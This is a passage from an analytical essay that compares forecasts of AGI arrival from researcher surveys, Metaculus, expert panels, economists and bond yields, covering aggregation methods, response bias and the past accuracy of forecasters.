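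| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table gives 2110 as the median for occupations, where Grace and colleagues have 2116.)

The new curves fit individual respondents' answers much better but barely change the combined result. Showing how much respondents disagree doesn't change the combined curve either, but it matters a lot for how people should read that curve. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

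Adamczewski pools the answers to both questions and gives each question equal weight, although more people answered the one about tasks. This pulls the median away from 2047, the date for tasks, towards the much later date for occupations. He did this because reports of the survey mostly leave out the date for occupations. Of seven articles he found that gave either date, six gave only the one for tasks.

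The merger can't explain the last column, however. The average of two curves lies between them, so merging under the original method would have put the 80% date between 2110 and 2843. Adamczewski's date of 2103 is earlier than both, so it must come from taking the median.

If three people give probabilities of 5%, 30% and 95% that automation will have arrived by a certain year, their mean is 43% and their median is 30%. For early years, most respondents give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which raises the mean above the median. For late years, most are nearly certain that automation will have arrived, and a few doubters pull the mean below the median. The median's curve is therefore steeper than the mean's. The effect is extreme for occupations in 2100, because respondents cluster near 0% and near 100%, and the median can move from one cluster to the other when a few people change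 their answers.

The median thus makes a divided group look fairly confident. Adamczewski says he has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean, and chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. The mean seems better for someone who has no idea which researchers to believe, because the researchers' disagreement is a reason to be uncertain. The dates of 2048 and 2103 probably make the period in which automation might arrive look too narrow.

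He also tried averaging the respondents' odds, the method behind the logarithmic pool. This failed because many people had answered exactly 0% or 100%, and one such answer can determine the result. When he raised probabilities below about 10% to that level and lowered those above about 90% to that level, the result was close to the ordinary mean. The original method therefore gives little weight to the difference between a researcher's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of automation and another's estimate of one in a thousand.

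The merged median of 2073 is a reasonable answer for someone who needs a single date and has no view about which question is better. But it combines the answers of two groups that answered differently, and perhaps few people in either group believed it. 80,000 Hours considers the task question more relevant to when AI might speed up scientific research, so someone trying to estimate that has little reason to give the occupation answers half the weight.

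### Incentives, time and expertise

AI Impacts pays respondents $50 each to complete the survey and nothing extra for accuracy, so they have little reason to spend long on it. The questionnaire for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave an estimated completion time of about 15 minutes. It also covered the risks of AI, so respondents are unlikely to have spent more than a minute or two on a typical timeline forecast. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel spent about eight minutes on each question.

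AI Impacts asked test respondents to talk aloud as they answered, to find out how they understood each question. That should reduce misunderstandings, but it doesn't help when a respondent has no opinion. The framing effect is probably the best measure of this problem, since a researcher with a settled view of when HLMI will arrive would have little reason to change it by 20 years when the question is asked in a different form.

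Expertise in AI may not help much in forecasting its progress. 80,000 Hours points out that someone can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm without being good at judging broad trends or assigning probabilities. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts in the AI Impacts FAQ that the predictions vary so much that individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate on average. She adds that this doesn't show whether the group's combined answer is any good. Averaging the answers cancels out errors in opposite directions but doesn't remove an error that most of the field shares.

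Career interest is one possible source of shared error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential. That seems likely, because people who expected the field to stagnate had a reason to work on something else, and researchers benefit when funders expect rapid progress. There doesn't appear to be a good estimate of how many years earlier this makes their forecasts. Researchers' forecasts of nearer milestones have tended to be too late, which is the opposite of what hype would produce. They also gave their own job only a 10% chance of being automatable by 2043, so a flattering view of how hard AI research is may make some of their dates later.

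### Who answers

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted didn't take part in its survey, and in 2024 about 90% didn't. The results therefore depend heavily on whether these researchers think differently from those who answered. For example, if the 15% who answered in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an average chance of 50% by some year, and the other 85% would have given 40%, the average for everyone would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40%, or 41.5%.

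A low response rate doesn't show that the researchers who reply have different views from those who don't. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A 2025 survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way got 4%. AI Impacts tries to stop opinions about AI from affecting who replies. It writes to researchers individually, and in 2023 it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2022 it tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for warning about AI. Before reminders, each version had a response rate of 8% or 9%.

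In the 2023 survey, 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the last page, and respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Around 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, which could bias the results slightly.

AI Impacts was also able to compare respondents with some of the people who didn't reply. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They were around a tenth of the researchers contacted, so they made up roughly 6.6% of respondents instead of 10%. Correcting this would move the combined probability for any year by at most 3.4 percentage points, and by that much only if women and men disagreed completely. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI earlier than others, so correcting for their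 lower response rate would probably make the combined date somewhat earlier.

Grace thinks that people who worry about AI are probably the most eager to reply, as is often suspected, but that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as respondents overall.

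This is a strong reply to the claim that activists produced the extinction figures. It is less helpful for AI timelines, because two groups can agree about the danger and disagree about the date. None of these checks can detect a difference of opinion between people of the same sex, background and level of interest. Among the 12 people who used a link in the 2024 invitation to explain why they weren't taking part, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. That is too few to estimate anything, but some researchers clearly do decline because of their views.

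Even so, the surveys have the advantage over websites and volunteer panels of reaching people who never chose to join the debate about AI timelines. Nearly nine in ten respondents had no particular interest in the social effects of superhuman AI, and many of them still gave HLMI a substantial chance within 20 years. Grace argues that even unreliable guesses can disprove a belief about the field, such as that nobody who works on AI is worried about it. By the same reasoning, the surveys can disprove the claim that only enthusiasts and company executives expect human-level AI within a few decades.

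The sample also misses people who no longer publish. Leading AI companies have published less and less at the six venues, and Portfolio reports that their researchers are probably under-represented as a result. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025, and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. If academics also expect HLMI later than company researchers do, including more company researchers would make the survey's HLMI date earlier. Company researchers have seen more of the newest systems than academics have, but they also have more to gain if people believe AGI is close.

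## Putting the answers on one scale

A Metaculus date, a survey median and a bond yield have to be converted into probabilities of the same event by the same year before anyone can compare or average them. The end of 2039 is a convenient cutoff because it is close to dates that several of the groups gave.

### Four events in order

The sources cover four main events, roughly from weakest to strongest: AI passes a benchmark-based test of AGI, beats professionals at non-physical work, becomes able to do all human work, and makes the economy grow by 30% a year. The table splits the third event in two because the researchers gave such different answers about tasks and occupations.

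| Event | Source | By end of 2039 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a four-part AGI test | Metaculus users, Feb and Jul 2026 | 70–78% | 89–93% |
| AI beats professionals at non-physical work | Panel of AI experts, Apr–May 2026 | 20% | 40% |
| Machines can do every task | AI researchers, Dec 2024 | about 44% | about 54% |
| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, Oct 2023 | about 11% | about 19% |
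| Growth of 30% a year, or extinction | 30-year US bonds, Nov 2026 | No direct estimate | 11–66% by 2056, depending on the baseline |

Most of these figures need some interpolation. The July reading from Metaculus is a median, October 2032, so a probability for 2039 requires an assumed curve. The simplest curve has the same chance of arrival every year. If the median is m years away, the probability of arrival within t years is then

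1 − (1/2)^(t/m)

In July the median was 6.2 years away and the end of 2039 was 13.4 years away, which gives a 78% chance of AGI by then. The February median of 2033 gives 70% by the same date and 29% by the end of 2029. Metaculus users gave 25% for the end of 2029, so the curve fits tolerably well in the near term. The 2050 figures are much less reliable, because a few more users who expect AGI very late or never would lower them a lot.

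The researchers' combined curve from October 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 20% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 35% by 2039. In the December 2024 survey, the median was five years earlier. If the whole curve shifted by the same amount, the chance by 2039 rose to the earlier curve's figure for 2044, about 44%.

Ordering the events by difficulty helps to separate real disagreements from differences in definition. Metaculus users give a higher probability than the panel does, but they are forecasting an easier event, so both could be right. The researchers' forecast, however, contradicts the panel's. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also beat professionals at non-physical work, so the panel's event should be at least as likely as the researchers', yet the panel gives it 20% and the researchers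 give theirs 44%.

The panel's event happens only when a product is on sale and most panellists agree that it qualifies, which could explain why the panel's dates are later. But the panel doesn't reach 44% until about 2053, so recognition would have to take around 14 years. It seems more likely that the two groups disagree, or that the researchers' quick answers to a question about "every task" don't mean quite what they appear to.

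The Metaculus test doesn't fit neatly into the order. It requires a robot that can assemble a model car, which the panel's definition doesn't, but it doesn't require professional-level work. Converting it into the panel's event therefore takes two more judgments: how likely AI is to beat professionals by 2039 if it has passed the Metaculus test by then, and how likely if it hasn't. With invented values of 60% and 5%, and a 75% chance of passing the test, the result is

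0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 5% ≈ 46%

Lowering the 60% to 40% gives 31%. So a reader who thinks an AI that passes the test would still be unable to do a lot of professional work can accept the Metaculus forecast and still be fairly close to the panel's estimate.

The same people also give very different dates for easier and harder milestones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and superforecasters gave the same chance for 2028. Both groups expected AGI to take about two decades longer.

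### The panel's AGI forecast

The panel's AGI question has two parts. Panellists first gave the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI does non-physical work better than professionals did in 2025. They then gave dates for this, assuming it happens.

Multiplying the experts' median answers, 80% for AGI before 2100 and then the conditional chance for each year, gives the unconditional probabilities:

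- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional median for AGI is therefore later than 2050. An unconditional probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the answers for 2050 and 2065. A straight line between them puts the unconditional median near 2057. The remaining 20% covers AGI after 2100, AGI that never comes, and an AI that kills everyone before the panel can agree about it.

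This calculation multiplies the median answers to two questions. The product equals the median panellist's probability if the people who are most confident that AGI will come before 2100 also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions. Otherwise the product can be wrong, as in this invented panel of three.

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Product |
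|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Bob | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Charlie | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The product of the medians is 40%, twice the median of the products. The real error is probably much smaller, since someone who doubts that AGI will arrive this century is unlikely to expect it early if it does. Anyone with the individual answers could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

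Superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, and their conditional median was 2047. That makes a 40% chance by 2047, compared with about 35% for the experts. The two groups answered identical questions in the same weeks and differed by about five percentage points, while forecasts for 2039 from Metaculus users and the panel's experts differ by at least 50 points. This suggests that the type of forecaster matters less than the event being forecast and who chose to take part. However, panellists also saw the same background information, which probably brought their answers closer together.

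### How much growth AGI would bring

Comparing the panel's forecast with bond yields requires a further estimate of what AGI would do to the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, and 38 superforecasters to predict US growth. Participants took eight hours on average, far more time than people have for most surveys about AI, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

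Participants made one forecast based on everything they believed, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. This arguably requires more than the panel's definition of AGI. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters 12.6%.

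| Group | Growth in 2045–49, all things considered | If AI progress is rapid | 80% interval, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% a year | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

No group forecast growth close to 30%, even for a period that begins 15 years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. The panel gave similar answers in the summer of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel's median expert predicted that rapid progress would bring 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, so the chance of 30% must be lower.

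The economists mostly explained their forecasts by how long new technologies take to spread. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

These growth forecasts may be too low, or at least too confident. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. They also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, and the AI experts' 90th percentile reached the cap, so the pooled results can't show how likely the experts thought 30% growth was. Only about 3% of the economists and AI experts they contacted completed the survey. GDP may also be a poor measure of a world with such fast growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects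 of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, reports that some of the participants who expected the fastest growth doubted that US GDP would still mean much, or that the US would still exist.

Economic theorists sometimes give much higher odds. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave AI that could broadly replace human labour a roughly 50% chance of causing explosive growth by 2100. The argument is that more output would pay for more AI, and because such AI could also do research, it would produce more ideas, which would raise output further.

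This disagreement may matter more than the one about when AGI will arrive. In the economists' forecasts for 2030, disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16% of the total variance, while disagreement about the likelihood of each level accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 16% could come from economists interpreting the same scenario differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference.

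People can also think AI will be hugely important without expecting explosive growth. The panel's experts gave an average chance of 35% that by 2040 AI would rank at least with agriculture on a scale of technological importance. They gave AGI a chance of about 22% by the same year, although that figure comes from medians rather than an average. A forecast that AI will be "transformative" in this sense is therefore a poor guide to the growth or interest rates the same people expect.

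### From an AGI date to a bond yield

Two assumptions are enough to connect an AGI timeline to the event that matters for bonds. Let k be the chance that AGI eventually brings explosive growth, and L the number of years this takes. Then

P(explosive growth by year y) = k × P(AGI by year y − L)

Suppose k is one in three and L is ten years. These values are invented, though one in three lies between the survey answers and Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, and ten years matches Alexander's median guess for the diffusion gap. With these values, the panel's 20% chance of AGI by 2039 becomes about a 7% chance that explosive growth begins by 2049.

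That would barely move bond yields. A 30-year bond bought at the end of 2026 matures at the end of 2056, so the relevant figure is the chance of AGI by 2046, about 33% on the panel's forecast. A third of that is 11%. Under the earlier shortcut, a chance p of transformative AI before maturity adds about −ln(1 − p)/T to the yield, which here is 0.4 percentage points. This is probably an overestimate, because growth that starts just before the bond matures has little time to make the bondholder rich.

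The same method shows when a conflict with bond yields reappears. The next table gives the rise in the 30-year yield for different values of k and L. The Metaculus column extends the July median with a constant yearly chance and treats the Metaculus test as if it were AGI. For the 20-year lag, the panel's column assumes the chance of AGI rises in a straight line from zero in 2026 to 20% in 2039.

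| Chance that AGI brings explosive growth | Lag | Panel's timeline | Metaculus timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 20 years | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |
| One in three | 10 years | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| One in three | None | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Certain | 20 years | 0.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Certain | 10 years | 1.3 points | 7.6 points |
| Certain | None | 2.2 points | 11.3 points |

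The panel's timeline is compatible with bond yields even under the most extreme assumptions, where AI would account for 2.2 points of November's 3.19% yield and leave about 1%. Chow and colleagues report that the 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022, so a rate of 1% without AI would not be strange.

The Metaculus timeline conflicts with yields only for people who are fairly sure that AGI would bring explosive growth. If explosive growth were certain and the lag were ten years, the interest rate without AI would have to be −4.4%, well below the −2.4% at which the UK borrowed in 2021. With a one-in-three chance of explosive growth, the rate without AI would be about 2%, which is unremarkable. The conflict becomes hard to avoid when that chance exceeds about three quarters, because the rate without AI would then have to be lower than the US average for November 2021.

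The date of AGI has little effect on bond yields when k is low. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, a one-in-three chance of explosive growth would leave a two-in-three chance that the bond kept its full value, so the yield could rise by at most −ln(2/3)/30, or about 1.4 percentage points. Current yields are therefore consistent with expecting AGI in 2028 while sharing the economists' views on growth. They conflict only with the beliefs of people who are confident both that AGI will arrive soon and that explosive growth will follow within a decade or so.

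Growth well below 30% would also affect yields, though not by much at the probabilities in the survey. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and raises growth from 2.5% to 3.5%, expected growth rises by 0.14 percentage points. With σ = 1 in the Ramsey rule, interest rates would rise by about the same amount.

### Adding the risk of extinction

Extinction needs its own calculation, because it affects bonds without any growth and without waiting for companies to adopt AI. Suppose AGI has a chance d of killing everyone soon after it arrives. The probability that matters for a bond maturing in year y is then

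d × P(AGI by y) + (1 − d) × k × P(AGI by y − L)

If d is 10%, and k and L are as in the illustration, the panel's timeline implies a 4.8% chance of extinction by 2056 and a 9.8% chance of explosive growth. Together these would add about 0.5 percentage points to the yield, compared with 0.4 without the risk of extinction.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause outcomes as bad as human extinction. The questions set no date, so using the answers here requires an assumption about how soon after AGI such an outcome would come.

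The panel's forecasts do have dates but cover a smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert put this at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Extinction is only one such catastrophe, so these figures are upper limits on its probability. Even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, a 5% chance by 2050 would add only about 0.2 percentage points to interest rates.

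A catastrophe with survivors might lower interest rates. Chow and colleagues point out that people have a reason to save for a disaster they could live through, but not for extinction. The panel's forecast of a catastrophe therefore can't stand in for extinction in a model of bond yields, because it includes survivable disasters, which may lower yields, while extinction risk would raise them.

People who expect AGI very soon and think it is very dangerous still hold views that conflict with bond yields, whatever they think about growth. With the Metaculus timeline and a 90% chance that AGI kills everyone, extinction alone would add almost 7 percentage points to the 30-year yield. These people would have to believe that investors are badly wrong, or that investors can't profit from correctly predicting extinction.

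### Years and survey dates

Using a common event doesn't help if a source provides little information about the year in question. Each source is reasonably informative for the following years.

| Source | Useful years | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| AGI event contracts | 2026 to 2029 | The last deadline is the end of 2029, and the contracts concern announcements |
| Metaculus users | Roughly 2028 to the late 2030s | Later years depend heavily on the assumed curve |
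| 30-year bonds | Up to about 2050 | Later changes have little time to affect a bond that matures in 2056 |
| Panel of AI experts | 2039 to 2065 | Earlier and later years need extrapolation |
| Economists' survey | Growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49 | No forecasts for the years between |
| AI researchers, on tasks | About 2030 to the 2060s | Respondents considered fixed periods of up to 40 or 50 years |

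For a decision about 2030, it therefore makes sense to rely mainly on Metaculus and to use event contracts only to judge what companies might announce. For 2050, the panel and the researchers give direct answers, and bonds are a check on the more extreme views. The table is little help in choosing between 2098 and 2116 as the date by which machines could do every occupation.

Forecasts made in different months also need adjusting to the same date. One step is to convert them to calendar years, because "20 years away" meant 2043 in 2023 but means 2046 at the end of 2026.

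If nothing else changes, the chance of HLMI by a fixed year falls as time passes without it. The researchers' curve gave HLMI perhaps an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If it has not arrived by then, and nobody has learned anything else, their 44% chance of HLMI by 2039 falls to (44 − 8) / (100 − 8), or 39%. But researchers have probably changed their minds since December 2024. If their dates kept moving five years earlier every 14 months, their figure for 2039 would have risen to about 53% by the end of 2026. A reasonable estimate of their answer now is therefore between 39% and 53%, though the upper end assumes that a trend between just two surveys continued.

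Repeated answers to the same question from the same people would be a better measure of the change. For example, Metaculus's median for AGI moved by only a few months between February and July 2026, so the panel's spring forecasts need little adjustment to be compared with the July Metaculus reading. The adjustment to December is more doubtful, because several forecasters shortened their timelines in November. The panel's 20% may be lower than what its members would give at the end of the year.

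Views on AI progress also seem to change faster than views on its economic effects. Karger and colleagues collected their forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. In February, members of the expert panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than participants in the economists' survey did, but the two groups' growth forecasts were about the same. So an old estimate of how AGI would affect growth probably needs less updating than an old estimate of when AGI will arrive.

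Bond yields should come from the same weeks as the forecasts they are used to test. The 30-year real yield averaged 2.73% in May 2026, when the panel was finishing its AGI forecasts, and had reached 3.19% by late November. That rise of almost half a percentage point is larger than the effect of the panel's timeline in the main illustration.

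## How accurate each source has been

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival yet, so readers have to judge each source by its record on other questions. The best records are for forecasts of geopolitical events a few months ahead. Far fewer forecasts about AI, or about anything decades ahead, have been scored.

### Markets and polls on the same questions

The Good Judgment Project, the university team that identified the first superforecasters, also ran the best comparison of markets and polls. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, reports results for more than 2,400 people who forecast 261 events over two seasons of the IARPA tournament. The project randomly assigned people to trade in a prediction market, which ranked them by earnings, or to give probabilities in a poll, which ranked them by Brier score. The analysis excluded superforecasters,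 according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. Polls of forecasters working in teams beat the market when the researchers favoured recent forecasts and people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The polls had their biggest advantage at the start of long-running questions.

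The project also tested prices and stated beliefs from the same people. In the tournament's third year, it required 535 traders to state a probability whenever they placed an order. The scores below cover 113 questions and use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which always forecasting 50% scores 0.5.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Last market price | 0.227 |
| Plain average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
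| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Same, with more weight on accurate people | 0.217 |
| Same, moved further from 50% | 0.210 |

Whether the poll was more accurate than the market therefore depended on how the traders' answers were averaged. The best version of the poll was only slightly more accurate, by about as much as giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%, and the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.15). The average of the price and this version of the poll was significantly more accurate than the price alone, so the traders' answers contained information that their trades had not put into the price.

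Stated probabilities were more accurate when a question had months to run, and prices were more accurate just before it closed. The early advantage of stated probabilities came mostly from better separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The data therefore don't support explaining it by traders' reluctance to lock up money, which should mainly make prices too high or too low. Both prices and stated probabilities also tended to be too high. In the first half of the time a question was open, events priced at 41 to 50 cents happened only about a quarter of the time.

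Who was forecasting mattered more than whether they used a market or a poll. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared four groups on 136 questions from the tournament's fourth season.

| | Other forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Superforecasters had about 21% less error than the other forecasters, although there were far fewer of them. Their plain average scored 15% better than the other forecasters' fully adjusted average. The difference between polls and markets was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Superforecasters partly chose which of the two to join, so this comparison is less reliable for them.

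These results are of limited use for judging forecasts of AI timelines. The median question in the tournament lasted only 82 days. The markets used play money, so the results don't show how accurate Kalshi or Polymarket would be. They may also overstate the accuracy of AGI contracts, which few people trade. Atanasov and colleagues found that on questions with little activity, markets were more accurate when an automated dealer always offered to trade than when traders had to wait for someone to trade with.

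The researchers also chose the settings for their weighted averages using results from earlier seasons. There are no earlier seasons of AGI questions, so someone who pools AGI forecasts has to guess the settings or use a plain average, and the poll's plain average was less accurate than the market.

### AI milestones since 2022

Superforecasters did much worse on AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group gave to four results that AI later achieved.

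| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
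| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives a measure of how much more. If the results were independent, superforecasters gave the whole set a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and experts about 1 in 500. The results would then favour the experts' view by a factor of about 65. (Statisticians call this a Bayes factor: how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.)

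The results were not independent, though, because the same improvements in language models produced all of them. If they count as a single surprise, the factor is only about 2.5, the ratio of the two averages.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Green technology was one area where superforecasters came closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on green technology. Their poor AI forecasts may therefore come as much from a general expectation of slow change as from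 ignorance of AI.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend continues. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The tournament therefore doesn't support preferring a panel's median to an extended trend in AI progress.

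The institute's current panel may be underestimating AI again. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete software tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. METR's result 18 days after the survey opened was 3 hours 6 minutes, more than four fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the forecast.

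This question doesn't resolve until the end of the year, and results should exceed the median half the time, so one that does doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. A single model release also caused the whole jump. But the panellists had seen several years of faster progress than people expected, and they seem to have allowed too little for another jump.

None of the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' surveys has resolved yet, and the forecasts for nearer milestones are hard to score. Respondents forecast when something will become feasible, which may happen without anyone demonstrating it. They also give a range of dates, so a milestone that arrives ten years before the median date may still fall within the range.

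Revisions to the surveys' HLMI date partly test their accuracy. If forecasters use all the information they have, their next revision should be as likely to lower the probability of HLMI by a given year as to raise it. Otherwise they could predict the change and should make it now. The surveyed researchers' median date moved earlier all three times, so the probability they gave to HLMI by any year around the middle of the century probably rose each time. Three rises in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. The last two may both be reactions to the same wave of chatbots, so this is only weak evidence that researchers were too cautious.

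Metaculus has even less of a track record on AGI. Its users once gave 14 April 2026 as the median date for weakly general AI, and the question was still open in July. But a median date implies an even chance that the event will come later, so someone who had been certain it wouldn't happen by 14 April would gain a Bayes factor of only 2 over them. The users' dates for the more demanding system have moved both later and earlier, unlike the researchers' dates, which have drifted in one direction.

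One AGI contract, Polymarket's on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2025, has also reached its deadline. It last traded at 0.1%. That price was presumably right, but traders didn't need much foresight so close to the deadline.

### What benchmark errors say about AGI

Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores may also expect AGI too late, depending on how much of the wait for AGI consists of progress on the skills that tests measure. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster expected AI to need 12 years to pass a certain mathematics test, and it passed in three. The same forecaster also gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, as the superforecasters did in 2022.

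The same error on a test can imply different dates for advanced AI, depending on how much of the remaining progress the test measures. If all the obstacles fall four times as fast as expected, the remaining 38 years shrink to 9.5, and the date moves from 2060 to about 2032. If tests measure half of the remaining progress, and the other half takes as long as expected, the wait is 19/4 + 19, or about 24 years, and the date becomes 2046. If they measure none of it, the date stays at 2060.

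We can't tell from the resolved questions which case is closest. All four AI results in the tournament are on problems with known answers or clear marking schemes. As Naam argues, AI may do worse on ordinary work, where success is harder to check. A forecasting error on mathematics problems is therefore better evidence about when AI will automate mathematical research than about when it will run a hotel.

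The step from AGI to economic change is longer, because companies and governments have to adopt the technology. The green-technology forecasts show that superforecasters can overestimate adoption. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide already existed, but by 2024 they were removing only a thirtieth of what superforecasters had expected. High costs and slow construction could delay AI too, especially where it needs power stations or robots, though software spreads more easily than industrial plant.

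Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. Someone who correctly predicted which countries could build a bomb but assumed they would all do it would have badly overestimated the number of nuclear powers. Germany, Japan and Sweden could plausibly have built one and haven't. India set off a nuclear device in 1974 but waited until 1998 to test weapons and openly become a nuclear power. Governments had political reasons to hold back that most employers won't have with AI.

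Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists after the Olympiad result, and the economists still didn't expect explosive growth. They may be repeating the forecasters' mistake, or they may be right that test scores have little to do with the obstacles to growth. We can't tell which from the forecasts that have resolved so far.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on resolved questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100, to see whether people with good short-term records agreed about the long term. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

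This result means that the scores so far don't identify whose long-term views to trust. It doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless beyond a few years, because 38 questions give only a noisy measure of skill. Suppose differences in skill account for a quarter of the variation in people's scores, and the rest is luck. A true correlation of 0.4 between skill and long-term views would then appear as a correlation of 0.4 × √0.25, or 0.2, between scores and long-term views.

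### Forecasts over decades

Few old long-range forecasts can be scored, which makes it hard to judge how far ahead people can predict. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy looked for such forecasts and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. Its *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether the prediction was correct depends on if "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so a reader can't tell a confident mistake from a reasonable guess.

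Open Philanthropy had doubts about the results of a study it commissioned to check at least 400 long-range forecasts. For example, a 1975 forecast said that certain space-communication stations would have two large antennas and one smaller one in 1985. The study counted it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

Philip Tetlock's earlier work on political experts avoids most of these problems. It found that their accuracy was low and fell modestly at longer ranges. By the scoring that Open Philanthropy describes, the experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% at longer ranges, mostly three to five years. People sometimes cite the work as showing that expert accuracy falls to chance within five years, and Tetlock himself has written that it declined "toward chance", but these figures show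 a smaller decline.

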